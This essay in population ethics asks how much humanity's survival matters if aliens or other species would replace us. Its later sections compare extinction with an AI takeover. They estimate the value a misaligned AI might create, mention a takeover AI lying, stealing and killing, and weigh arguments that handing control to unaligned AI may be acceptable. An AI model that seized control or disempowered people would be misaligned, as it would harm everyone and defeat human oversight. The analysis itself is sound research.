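Suppose there are 900 aliens, each with a welfare of 10, and we add 100 descendants, each with a welfare of 6. The average falls from 10 to 9.6, so this is a loss on the average view, even though all the new lives are good. If the aliens' welfare were only 2, the same 100 lives would raise the average to 2.4 and be a gain. On the total view, they add 600 units of welfare in both cases.

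The average view also has the ugly implication that creating miserable people can make the world better. If the 900 aliens had a welfare of −10, adding 100 people with a welfare of −6 would raise the average to −9.6. Philosophers often discuss the average view but rarely endorse it.

Still, the average view seems to offer a way to resist the arguments of Parfit and Bostrom. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We can raise everyone's welfare to 2, or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, raising everyone's welfare adds 1 to the average, while creating new people adds less than 0.5, however many we create.

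### Why a large background makes numbers matter again

That example leaves out everyone else in the universe. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for the beings who will exist whatever we choose. They prove that if this population is large enough, the average view behaves much like the total view.

Suppose we can add either a thousand people with a welfare of 100 or a million people with a welfare of 1. If nobody else exists, the average view favors the thousand because their average welfare is higher. But suppose there are also 200,000 other beings with an average welfare of zero. Adding the thousand gives an overall average of about 0.50, and adding the million gives about 0.83, so the million are now better. The ranking switches once there are more than 110,000 other beings. When the other beings greatly outnumber either group, neither group changes the size of the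 whole population much, so the average changes roughly in proportion to the total welfare each group adds.

This is awkward for people who adopted the average view to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent lives. The average view avoids this conclusion when we compare whole worlds, but not when we compare possible additions to a large world.

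More generally, if the background has an average welfare of *c*, the average view comes to rank outcomes like a critical-level view on which each being counts for its welfare minus *c*. A life below *c* then makes the world worse even if it is worth living. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less when there are already many. Several theories that penalize inequality also become additive, with more weight on gains to the worse off.

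One theory Tarsney and Thomas examine behaves very differently. It ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. If the fraction is 0.9 and nobody else exists, adding one person with a welfare of 98 and another with 1,000 is better than adding two with 99. But if there are already 86 people with a welfare of 100, adding the two with 99 is better, because the person with 1,000 would rank above all 86 and get so little weight that their welfare would hardly count. Tarsney and Thomas count results like this against the theory, which seems right.

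They also calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce existential risk. They assume ten billion people today with a welfare of 1, a 50% chance of catastrophe, and 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 if we avoid it. The background has an average welfare of zero. The table, derived from their results, shows the reduction in risk that would justify giving up 1% of everyone's welfare.

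| View | Background population | Reduction in risk worth 1% of everyone's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 1 in 200 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level | Any size | 1 in 2 billion |

On the average view, a crowded universe can make our survival far more important relative to helping people alive today, the opposite of what Tabarrok's point about our small share suggests. Anything we do changes the average less when the background population is larger, but this dilutes the benefit of helping ten billion people just as much as the benefit of adding 10¹⁷ more.

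The background could be this large even without aliens. Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Even the mammals alone, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, are equivalent to about 10¹³ humans.

The average view looks unattractive whether or not it counts beings we can no longer affect. Counting them makes the welfare of long-dead mammals affect how much we spend on preventing pandemics, which is strange. A defender could count only beings we can still affect, but Tarsney and Thomas show that people who do so can end up working against each other. Suppose A chooses between creating one person with a welfare of 0 who lives now and one with −1 who lives later. B then chooses between creating three people with a welfare of 5 and one with 6. If A creates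 the person with 0, B can no longer affect that person and so ignores them and creates the one with 6, for an overall average of 3. If A creates the person with −1, B does better by creating the three, for an average of 3.5. So A creates the person with −1, although both A and B would prefer the person with 0 and the three with 5.

Someone who accepts the version that counts everyone also needs to know how well off the background population is. If it consists mostly of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero, and the average view has much the same implications as the total view. If it consists mostly of members of advanced alien civilizations, the average could be almost anything. With a background of 10²⁰ beings whose average welfare is 3 instead of zero, the 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 would lower the overall average. Their existence would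 then count as a loss, half as large as the gain when the background average is zero. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), an earlier version of the paper, notes that a gain can become a loss in this way even if future people would be better off than people today.

On the average view, background civilizations that can never reach us can also make us much harder to replace. Suppose our descendants would have a welfare of 6 and the civilization that might replace us would have 5, with equally many people per galaxy. On the total view, *a/v* is 0.83, and with a displaced share of 0.64 our survival is worth 47% of what it would be if our galaxies otherwise stayed empty. On the average view, with a vast background averaging 4, only welfare above 4 counts, so *a/v* falls to 0.5 and the figure rises to 68%. If the replacements had a welfare of 3 instead, their lives would still be good, but they would lower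 the average, and the figure would be 132%.

### The animals we would leave behind

On the total view, other beings affect the value of our survival only if our survival changes how many of them there are or how they live, and on Earth it does both. For every person, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and about 10,000 vertebrates.

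Farming would stop if humanity died out, so the value of our survival includes the welfare of farmed animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think these animals' lives are probably bad on average, since 93% of them live on factory farms. They expect farming to improve or shrink as people care more about animals and meat substitutes get cheaper, though they note that meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years.

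Wild animals would mostly outlive us, so they belong in the baseline too. There would be more of them without us, because so far we have affected them mainly by destroying their habitat, which reduces their numbers. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether their lives are worth living, which nobody knows. The large mammals we tend to think of may live fairly well, but most wild animals belong to small species whose young nearly all die soon after birth, often painfully.

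Suppose humans stay on Earth, where human lives are worth 10 units of value and the lives of farmed animals are worth −4. Wild animals fill 90 units of habitat if we survive and 100 if only humans die out. The table shows how the value of our survival depends on the average welfare per unit of habitat and on what else dies out with us.

| Wild animals' welfare per unit of habitat | Only humans die out | All animals die out too |
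|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | 96 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | 16 | −84 |

If wild animals' lives are good, our survival is worse than a virus that kills only us, because we crowd those animals out. If their lives are bad, our survival is better than that virus but much worse than a disaster that kills everything. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* draws a similar contrast and notes that this contrast assumes the world stays as it is. The end of all life could be an improvement if the world is bad on balance and would remain so. But if only humans could ever end the suffering in nature, it would be bad for humans to die out and leave nature behind.

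That possibility can reverse the most disturbing figure in the table. People already vaccinate some wild animals. If our descendants learned to raise the average welfare in each unit of habitat from −1 to 0, our survival would be worth 106 units compared with the virus and 6 compared with the disaster that kills everything. So someone who thinks nature is full of suffering need not welcome the end of all life, unless they are also confident that our descendants would never do much to reduce that suffering.

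If our descendants settle space, the animals left on Earth will hardly affect the total value of the future. Bostrom's estimate of 10²³ people in the Virgo Supercluster is ten billion times the roughly 10¹³ vertebrates alive now. But our descendants might take animals with them, for instance to make other planets habitable, or build digital minds that can suffer and use them as tools. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which a civilization like ours spread through space with its farmed and wild animals. The total value was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. With the square root, a being with 10,000 times as many neurons as another counts for only 100 times as much, so the suffering of small wild animals outweighed the happiness of people. They have little confidence in the model's assumptions,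 and nobody knows which weighting is right.

### Suffering that our descendants could relieve

Our descendants might also find beings elsewhere who need help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if the universe already contains a lot of suffering, a civilization that could relieve it has more reason to survive. The most familiar possibility is animals on planets without a technological species. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also mention stranger possibilities, such as that we might come to care about fundamental physics if even simple matter has some form of experience. They expect most of the value to come from things nobody has thought of yet.

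This matters most to people who care mainly about preventing suffering. Suppose such a person expects our descendants to do half a unit of harm on balance in each of 100 galaxies, and expects others to do just as much in each of the 64 they would take without us. Our survival is then worth −18, because we would do 50 units of harm and prevent 32. Now suppose each galaxy already contains two units of suffering among wild animals, and our descendants would relieve half of it while the others would ignore it. That adds 100 units and brings the total to 82. If the others would relieve just as much in each of their 64 galaxies, our survival would add only 36 units of relief, and the total would be 18.

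The case for rescue is strongest if animals are common in the universe but civilizations are rare, because many beings would then need help and few others could give it. If life hardly ever begins, the galaxies we could reach contain nobody to rescue. If civilizations are common, many of the animals may get help without us, provided that those civilizations care about them.

Our descendants might also make things worse. They are unlikely to want other beings to suffer, but they could still do great harm as a side effect, as we do with factory farming. For example, they could destroy animals' habitat by mining a planet for minerals.

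### Trade and war

Contact with other civilizations would give our descendants another way to affect beings outside their own territory. Cook's simple models of war and trade, made for the Center on Long-Term Risk, help show how much this could raise or lower the value of our survival.

In the war model, each civilization's chance of winning is proportional to the territory it holds. The winner gets all the space it could have reached alone, and the losers get nothing. Suppose ten civilizations hold ten galaxies each, and each could have reached 40 alone. War would give each a one-in-ten chance of 40 galaxies, so its expected territory would fall from ten to four.

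Our value over replacement also depends on what would happen without us. If the other nine would fight anyway, the winner would still get 40 galaxies, so our survival would add nothing unless we would use them better. If the others would have lived in peace and our presence started the war, they would have kept at least their 90 galaxies without us, so our survival would lead to the loss of at least 50 galaxies.

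In the trade model, a civilization that wants to raise average welfare can pay others to help beings in their territory. Most possible trades offer low returns, and a few offer high ones. In one version, 37% of the available trades return more than they cost, and 14% return more than twice their cost. In a more generous version, these figures are 90% and 82%. Our survival adds nothing through trade if the civilization that would have taken our place would have paid for the same help.

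Even small effects on our neighbors could matter a great deal, because they may hold most of the space. In Finnveden's central estimate, our descendants would get 5% of the reachable universe, including 1.8% that would otherwise have stayed empty. If everyone uses space equally well, our survival adds only those 1.8 percentage points. If we also improved the neighbors' use of the other 95% by just 1%, that would add nearly one more point. A commenter on Tabarrok's post expected our small territory to limit our gains from trade, since we would have little to offer. A small territory would not limit the damage from war in the same way. If conflicts caused by our presence destroyed just 2% of the value in the neighbors' territory, the loss would be 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.8 points our survival adds.

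## Reasons to survive that no replacement would satisfy

So far we have assumed that a galaxy of happy aliens could make up for the loss of a galaxy of happy humans. Suppose that as soon as humanity died out, others took every galaxy our descendants would have had and lived just as well there. On the total view, our value over replacement in the long run would be zero. Most people would still want humanity to survive, and several philosophers think there are good reasons to want this.

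### The people alive now

A disaster that killed everyone would kill eight billion people who want to go on living, and happy strangers in their place wouldn't compensate them. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody in particular. People who never exist aren't worse off, so on this view the descendants we could have had in other galaxies don't count. Nor does anyone who might live there instead, so our survival matters just as much whether or not others would replace us.

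On this view, extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out. A virus that killed everyone would be a catastrophe. If people instead stopped having children and lived out their lives, the only losses would be those of the last generations, such as having nobody to care for them in old age. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) calls positions of this kind equivalence views. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards.

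The philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have argued that preventing happy people from being born doesn't make extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek dispute their assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing.

Miserable lives are a harder problem for person-affecting views. On a strict version, it wouldn't be bad if our replacements filled the galaxies with beings in agony, because nobody alive today would be worse off. Many defenders therefore add that creating miserable lives is bad, though creating happy ones isn't good. But then settling an empty universe would also be bad, because some of our descendants would be miserable. If our replacements would be miserable just as often, this objection to our survival would disappear, since the misery would exist with or without us.

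### Projects that need successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal life but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few of us would be indifferent. Cancer researchers carry on knowing that a cure may come only after they die, but they would probably lose heart if nobody were going to be alive to use it.

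To set aside grief for loved ones, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, yet Scheffler finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He allows that some things, such as friendship and relief from severe pain, would keep their importance.

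In *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, Hiller (2023) objects that the novel combines two losses, since the present generation will die and no other will follow it, so we can't tell from our horror which loss is worse. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, doubted that we would lose interest in the things we value for their own sake.

Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing on Earth just as humans disappear. He thinks this might provide some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as our own survival. We want to be able to imagine ourselves at home in the future, among people with whom we share a history.

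Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, thinks this has more to do with culture than with species. He imagines aliens who crash-land among the last old people of James's novel, eagerly learn human culture and soon debate whether Hamlet was really mad. The humans would still regret dying out, but not nearly as much. He also imagines aliens kidnapping the residents of Calgary and raising their descendants in total ignorance of human culture. Those descendants would be human but wouldn't carry on anything we had started.

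Crocker is probably right about Hamlet, though a cure for human cancers might be useless to aliens. On either account, the displaced share is a poor guide to whether our projects would survive. Aliens could finish our work only if they arrived in time to learn it, so a few thousand who did might finish more of it than a trillion happy aliens who arrived in ten million years.

Scheffler's later book, *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), groups such reasons under love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. The philosopher Hilary Greaves objects in a review that if the point is to make our own lives more valuable, it is "somewhat grotesque" to give that aim much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that this is the point and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that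 his reasons then add little to the usual view that future people matter.

If our replacements would be perfect, the first objection is much weaker, because the quadrillions of happy lives will exist anyway. The second objection becomes more serious. If we love humanity because future people matter, future aliens should satisfy us too.

Some reasons concern the past instead. Kaczmarek and Beard argued in 2020 that extinction would wrong people who made great sacrifices for later generations, since only good future lives can make those sacrifices worthwhile. Good lives for aliens wouldn't do that for the sacrifice of a soldier who died for his grandchildren. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops the idea that humanity has important work left to do. Aliens could do some of that work, such as proving our unproved theorems, but they couldn't make amends for wrongs that humans have done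 to one another. None of this requires humanity to last for billions of years, though, because a few more good centuries might be enough to make the sacrifices worthwhile and finish the work.

### Keeping what is already here

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to try to sustain it. He compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. If the last speakers of a language died, we would regret it even if their neighbors had just as many happy children who spoke another.

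On this view, even a perfect replacement leaves a loss. But sustaining humanity doesn't require a great many humans. One flourishing planet would be enough, and a few more would provide insurance. We also have to say what we are sustaining. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that the term is harder to define than it looks, and that its definition depends on what we value about humans. If we value their capacity for reason, aliens could have it too. If we value the biological species, our own descendants might redesign themselves and no longer belong to it.

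*Rescuing conservatism* (2011), by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, offers a reason to keep humanity even if aliens also have final value. Cohen defends a bias toward keeping what has value over replacing it with something of greater value. He thinks that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as a mere container for beauty. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think this attitude is properly applied to humanity itself. They could refuse to trade humans for aliens who were 5% happier. A review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out that the bias isn't absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify the trade.

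In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) gives several cases that Cohen's principle handles badly. We have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. If an existing forgery of a lost book by Aristotle had some value of its own, the principle would give us a reason to preserve it but none to recover the original. The same problem could arise after extinction. If aliens had replaced us and someone could bring humanity back from stored DNA, Cohen's principle would favor the aliens.

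Nebel prefers to protect valuable things for whom life can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. This clearly covers people, but it covers humanity only if a species has a good of its own, apart from its members' good, which is doubtful. If it doesn't, Nebel's principle protects the eight billion people alive now, as the person-affecting view does.

Two other explanations of Cohen's cases also give only limited reasons against replacing humanity. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) suggests that consequentialists can explain many of the cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. Aliens could not have our history, but they would have their own, possibly a longer one. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) appeals to the pain of losing things we are attached to. The prospect of extinction would cause plenty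 of that pain, but no humans would remain to feel it afterwards.

All these forms of conservatism protect what exists now. The galaxies our descendants might settle are not yet human places, so there is nothing human there to conserve.

### How much extra value?

In *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), James Fanciullo challenges everyone who thinks that humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He begins with a future in which every life is just barely worth living, which is better than extinction. He then changes the lives one at a time, so that each becomes just barely not worth living. He assumes that extinction would be better once all the lives have changed, and asks at which change it becomes better.

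If only welfare counts, survival becomes worse than extinction when total welfare falls below zero. Someone who believes in extra value beyond welfare could choose the same point, by saying that humanity has this value only while its total welfare isn't negative. Fanciullo replies that the extra value would then decide whether survival was better only when total welfare was exactly zero, so it would make no more difference than one barely good life. If the switch comes at a lower level of welfare, he sees no principled reason to choose any particular level. The problem remains even if the two kinds of value can be compared only roughly, like Einstein's genius and Bach's, because some future would still have to be the first that was definitely worse than extinction.

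Fanciullo admits that this doesn't prove the views false, and his complaint about arbitrary thresholds is weaker than he suggests. Nobody can say exactly how much kindness outweighs a given amount of dishonesty, yet most of us value both kindness and honesty. Even someone who counts only welfare has to decide how much joy makes up for an hour of agony.

The other half of his argument fails if we have replacements, because he compares humanity's survival with a world where nobody takes our place. If equally happy aliens would replace us, their welfare would equal ours, so any extra value that only humanity has would determine whether our survival is better than our replacement. This holds even if that value disappears whenever total welfare is negative. The value could be very large, but we still need to know how large, and Fanciullo is right that nobody has a principled way to find out.

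In a paper summarized by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. The utilitarian view, which counts only welfare, therefore can't explain why losing a utopian future would matter terribly but losing a dystopian one would not. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains this better. If it does, rational aliens could presumably supply that value too.

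### Taking our own side

Perhaps we are entitled to prefer humans simply because we are human. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who come to know us well and decide that the world would be better without us. Someone who weighed everyone's interests impartially might have to help them. Williams thought the natural question to ask such a person was which side they were on. Kahane thinks humans might matter to the universe, but Williams denied that they have to in order to matter to one another.

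Peter Singer answered that people ask this question in wars and in ethnic and religious conflicts to make dissenters look like traitors. He argues that species is no better a reason than race for giving someone's interests less weight.

Williams's example is of limited help here because his aliens plan to get rid of people who already exist. We can object to that without favoring our species, just as we could object if humans planned to get rid of peaceful aliens. A better test is whether we may prefer that future humans, rather than equally happy future aliens, live in a distant galaxy. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whom Crocker quotes, had a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for humanity to continue, but this gives people who lack that preference no reason to want humanity to continue.

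Even slight partiality toward humans would have large effects if it applied to every future life. If we give human welfare 10% more weight than alien welfare, *a/v* for perfect replacements falls from 1 to 0.91, and our survival keeps 9% of the value it would have in an empty universe. In Bostrom's supercluster, that 9% is equivalent to about 9 × 10²¹ people at any one time.

But ordinary partiality doesn't multiply like this. A mother may rescue her own child before her neighbor's, but that gives her no reason to prefer that she, rather than her neighbors, have a thousand more children. Bennett cared about the continuation of a "great biological and spiritual adventure", which could continue with far fewer than 10²³ people.

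Partiality could also conflict with doing the most good. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of its last generations, and that impartial reasons will eventually favor ending it. Our descendants would face such a conflict if they held galaxies that replacements would use much better. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, also thinks our concern for the species is reasonable from a personal point of view, but sees no impersonal reason to care about when it disappears.

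### The value of variety

Several kinds of civilization might be better than more of one kind. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Tabarrok's post, compared not worrying about humanity's extinction because other civilizations would replace us to not worrying about the loss of French, Arabic or Bengali because English, Mandarin and Hindi will survive. He suggested that a galaxy with many species, cultures and languages might be more resilient and interesting than one with a single culture, and that our descendants might have kinds of experience that no other species would have.

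Variety could make our survival valuable even if no galaxy would stay empty. Suppose again that each civilization creates value equal to the square root of the number of galaxies it holds, because more of the same adds less and less. This time civilizations share 100 galaxies equally, and if we die out, the others divide ours among themselves.

| Civilizations, including ours | Total value with us | Total value without us | What we add | As a share of the value we create |
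|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 59% |
| 10 | 31.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 51% |
| 100 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

If a civilization's value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies it has, we always add at least half of what we create, however many others there are. If value were proportional to space, we would add nothing in any row. The share we add depends on how quickly returns diminish. With a power of 0.9 instead of the square root, we would add only about 10% of what we create when ten civilizations share the region.

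The example also assumes that each civilization stays much the same throughout its territory. People in galaxies millions of light-years apart would have little contact and might come to differ from one another as much as from aliens. A neighbor who took our galaxies could then supply most of the missing variety. If variety makes the universe richer without making anyone happier, Fanciullo's question about how much value that adds applies here too.

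Miller himself also raised the doubt that a mixture of intelligent species might be more likely to end in catastrophic conflict, so a single peaceful civilization might be better. In the example with ten civilizations, our survival raises total value from 30 to 31.6. A risk of just over 10% that our presence would lead to a war destroying half of everything would cancel that gain.

### Against astronomical numbers

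These reasons may not be strong enough to give preventing extinction the priority that Bostrom's numbers were meant to justify. Greaves gives 10¹⁶ as a fairly conservative estimate of the number of future people. If nobody would replace us, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million saves an expected billion future lives. If perfect replacements would take our place, those lives don't depend on our survival, and the same cut saves an expected 800 of the people alive today.

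Humanity's final value could make up the difference only if it were worth about 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the value of everyone now alive. We should then accept the war that kills 99% of people if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. I doubt that anyone who compares humanity to a great work of art has so high a value in mind. If its final value were ten times that of everyone now alive, which is already a lot, the same cut in risk would be worth 8,800 lives.

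Larger reductions would still be very valuable. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people alive today, without counting anyone's projects or the value of humanity itself. That can justify a great deal of spending on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but not putting tiny reductions in risk ahead of everything else we could do for people.

Species partiality and variety could justify more, because they can grow with the number of future lives. Giving humans 10% more weight would make a one-in-ten-million cut in extinction risk worth about 90 million lives. But this kind of partiality is also the hardest to defend. Doubt about whether anyone would replace us is a better reason to keep extinction prevention a high priority. Even a 1% chance that the galaxies we could settle would stay empty without us makes the same cut worth ten million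 lives.

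## What replacement implies for choosing which risks to reduce

Replacement makes a catastrophe less bad in the long run only if the catastrophe leaves our galaxies free for others. A pandemic that killed every human would leave them free, but an AI system that killed every human and then settled space itself would not. Anyone who expects replacements therefore has a reason to treat the two disasters very differently.

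### Extinction and AI takeover

Suppose the value of our future is 1 and that, if we died out, others would take 64% of our galaxies and use them as well as we would. Extinction would then leave 0.64, a loss of 0.36. If an AI instead took all our galaxies and created nothing of value, the loss would be 1, about 2.8 times as large. In an otherwise empty universe, the loss would be 1 in both cases.

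An AI might also do some good or some harm with the galaxies. If it creates *u* of value per galaxy, the loss per galaxy is *v − u* from a takeover and *v − qa* from extinction. The takeover is therefore worse exactly when *u* is less than *qa*.

The table compares several disasters. It assumes a 40% chance that another species on Earth would take our place after a pandemic, and ignores that species' late start.

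| Disaster | Who could use our galaxies | Value left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills only humans | Another species from Earth, or aliens | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Something kills all complex life on Earth | Aliens | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| An AI takes over and does half as much good as we would | The AI | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An AI takes over and creates nothing of value | The AI | 0 | 1 |
| An AI takes over and does half as much harm as we would do good | The AI | −0.50 | 1.50 |

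In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant argued on these grounds that rogue AI deserves more effort than engineered pathogens or nanotechnology. Another used Finnveden's figures to estimate that, for someone who values aliens' use of space as highly as ours, preventing an AI takeover that would create nothing of value is about three times as good as preventing extinction.

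A third participant replied that many AI catastrophes might not end with an AI settling space. One reason, according to Riché, is that AI systems may master intellectual work before the physical work that keeps power plants and factories running. An AI could therefore become able to kill everyone before it could survive without us. If half of the AI systems that destroyed humanity never left Earth, the average loss from an AI catastrophe would be 0.68, or 1.9 times the loss from extinction.

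The figure of 2.8 also depends on aliens keeping control of their own AI. If half of them lost control to systems that created nothing of value, *a* would be only 0.5, even if the other half did as well as humans would if they kept control of their future. The loss from extinction would then be 0.68, and the loss from a worthless takeover would be only about 1.5 times as large.

### How much good a misaligned AI might do

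Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has asked which AI systems we could be content to leave in charge even if they didn't share our goals. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction left nothing of value, a good successor would have to do at least 90% as much good as an aligned AI. If replacements would restore 64% of the value, that threshold would rise to about 96%, because the gamble would be worth 96.4% as much as a guaranteed aligned AI.

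Christiano's tentative guess was that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value we lose by building it, though he thought the figure might fall to zero or rise above 90% after more reflection. If an aligned future is worth 1, *u* is 0.25 and the loss from a takeover is 0.75. That is about twice the loss from extinction if *q* is 0.64 and aliens are as good as we are. But if aliens would do only 40% as much good per galaxy, as in the earlier illustration, *qa* is 0.256 and the two disasters are almost equally bad. If nobody else would come, extinction is worse, with a loss of 1.

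Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves moral concern with one that would do good things with the universe. People who think of AI systems as our children tend to wish them well whatever they do. He thinks comparing AI systems to corporations would be just as accurate, and we have no good reason to assume that an automated PepsiCo would do anything worthwhile with the universe.

He also describes one kind of successor he might accept. We could simulate evolution until it produced a civilization, then test whether its members would hand their world to a similar civilization rather than risk extinction. We would give them control only if they passed. Civilizations that followed this policy would in effect swap places with one another. One reader objected that we would have to predict how these beings would act in situations we couldn't fully simulate, which might be as hard as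 aligning an AI.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic about *u*. AI systems learn largely from human data, so even misaligned ones might absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. They might also be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. Humans in control wouldn't behave like utilitarians. People mostly create other conscious beings to use them, as farmers do with livestock, and would probably spend most of the wealth from aligned AI on themselves. The essay concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral from the standpoint of total utilitarianism.

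If humans would be selfish, *v* is lower but *u* is no higher, and aliens would presumably be selfish too. If both would do only 0.4 units of good per galaxy, *qa* is again 0.256, and a takeover by an AI with a *u* of 0.25 is about as bad as extinction. One critic of the essay also expected people who reflected at length to become more altruistic, and doubted that most future beings would exist for economic reasons.

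The argument from human data is better, but a takeover would itself be evidence about the AI's values. Finnveden points out that developers will train AI systems not to disempower people, so a system that does it anyway has probably not learned what they hoped to teach it. It may also have had to lie, steal and kill to succeed. Consciousness wouldn't guarantee a good future either. An AI indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of workers that feel pain, if pain guided their behavior efficiently. Then *u* could be negative, which would make a takeover worse than extinction even in an otherwise empty universe.

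*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions and letting their values change as they reflect. The proposal is for systems that are already aligned, coherent and well tested, so it is a way to raise *v*. It gives no reason to expect much from an AI that seized control. Christiano also prefers an aligned AI to a good successor, because with an aligned AI we could still change our minds.

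### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché proposes the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which holds that changing humanity's chance of settling space matters little compared with improving what our descendants do if they settle it. Riché measures how true this is by dividing the value created if we never settle space by the value created if we do. On the figures given earlier, this ratio is about 0.75.

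Riché concludes that preventing extinction by nuclear war or engineered pandemics is worth 75% less in the long run, and that keeping a misaligned AI from settling space, which Riché calls "Plan B", becomes important. Riché also concludes that people working on AI safety should try to raise the chance that our civilization is aligned if it settles space, rather than the chance that an aligned civilization settles space.

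The second and third conclusions are easier to see in Riché's model. An aligned civilization from Earth creates 1 unit of value and a misaligned one creates nothing. If no civilization from Earth settles space, aliens create 75% of what ours would have created on average. In the optimistic version, we have a 50% chance of aligning AI. If we succeed, our civilization certainly settles space, and if we fail, the AI has a 50% chance of doing so. The table shows the gain for each unit of probability that a project shifts.

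| Project | No replacement | 75% replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keep misaligned AI from settling space | 0 | 0.50 |
| Make whoever settles space more likely to be aligned | 1 | 1 |

Riché also gives a version in which probabilities are harder to change when they are close to 0 or 1. With replacement, preventing extinction then scores 0.03, Plan B 0.12 and improving alignment 0.22. The last two figures are too high, because Plan B helps only in the half of cases where alignment fails, and improving alignment helps only in the three-quarters of cases where someone from Earth settles space. Correcting for this lowers them to 0.06 and 0.17. Plan B is still worth twice as much as preventing extinction, but improving alignment is worth more than five times as much as preventing extinction.

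One way to carry out Plan B is to train early AI systems to prefer not to colonize space, then remove this preference later if the systems turn out to accept correction. Plan B's value depends on *u*, because it replaces an AI's use of our galaxies with whatever would happen without the AI. If aliens would do 0.256 units of good per galaxy and the AI 0.25, stopping the AI would achieve almost nothing. If the universe were otherwise empty and the AI would do some good, stopping it would make things worse.

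Riché raises the possibility that some safety work could do harm in the long run. An early, weak AI might kill everyone and then fail to survive, leaving space open to aliens. Preventing that disaster might give us time to build a stronger misaligned AI that settles space. In the optimistic version of the model, aliens would create 0.5 units of value if we died out. Assuming that either an aligned civilization or a misaligned AI from Earth would settle space if we survived the weak AI, preventing the disaster would help only if the chance of the aligned outcome were above 50%.

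Riché thinks it fairly unlikely that any current kind of safety work is harmful overall. The possibility of long-run harm would be a poor reason to let a weak AI kill eight billion people. Stopping it would certainly save lives, while the long-run harm depends on guesses about aliens and on our failing at alignment afterwards. People who had survived one attempt would probably also try harder to prevent another.

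Funders could change their spending substantially and still support work on pandemics. Riché estimates that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI. A fund that supported biosecurity only for the sake of the distant future might cut its share sharply. A fund that also wanted to prevent ordinary pandemics would have less reason to do so, since the existence of aliens would not help the people those pandemics killed.

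### The exchange between MacAskill and Ord

MacAskill raised replacement with Ord in 2023, in comments quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. He thought one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving on Earth after us, and another 90% on aliens settling the solar systems that we would have settled. If the two chances are independent and these replacements would all do about as much good as we would, the expected loss from extinction would be only about 1% of our future's value, apart from the delay. The loss from an AI takeover that produced nothing of value would be a hundred times as large.

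MacAskill remarked that if aliens would settle the Milky Way anyway, someone would use its resources even if humans went extinct, so preventing our extinction would only change how they are used. He also pointed out that even if we fail to align AI, we can still make the future better or worse, since an AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something worthless.

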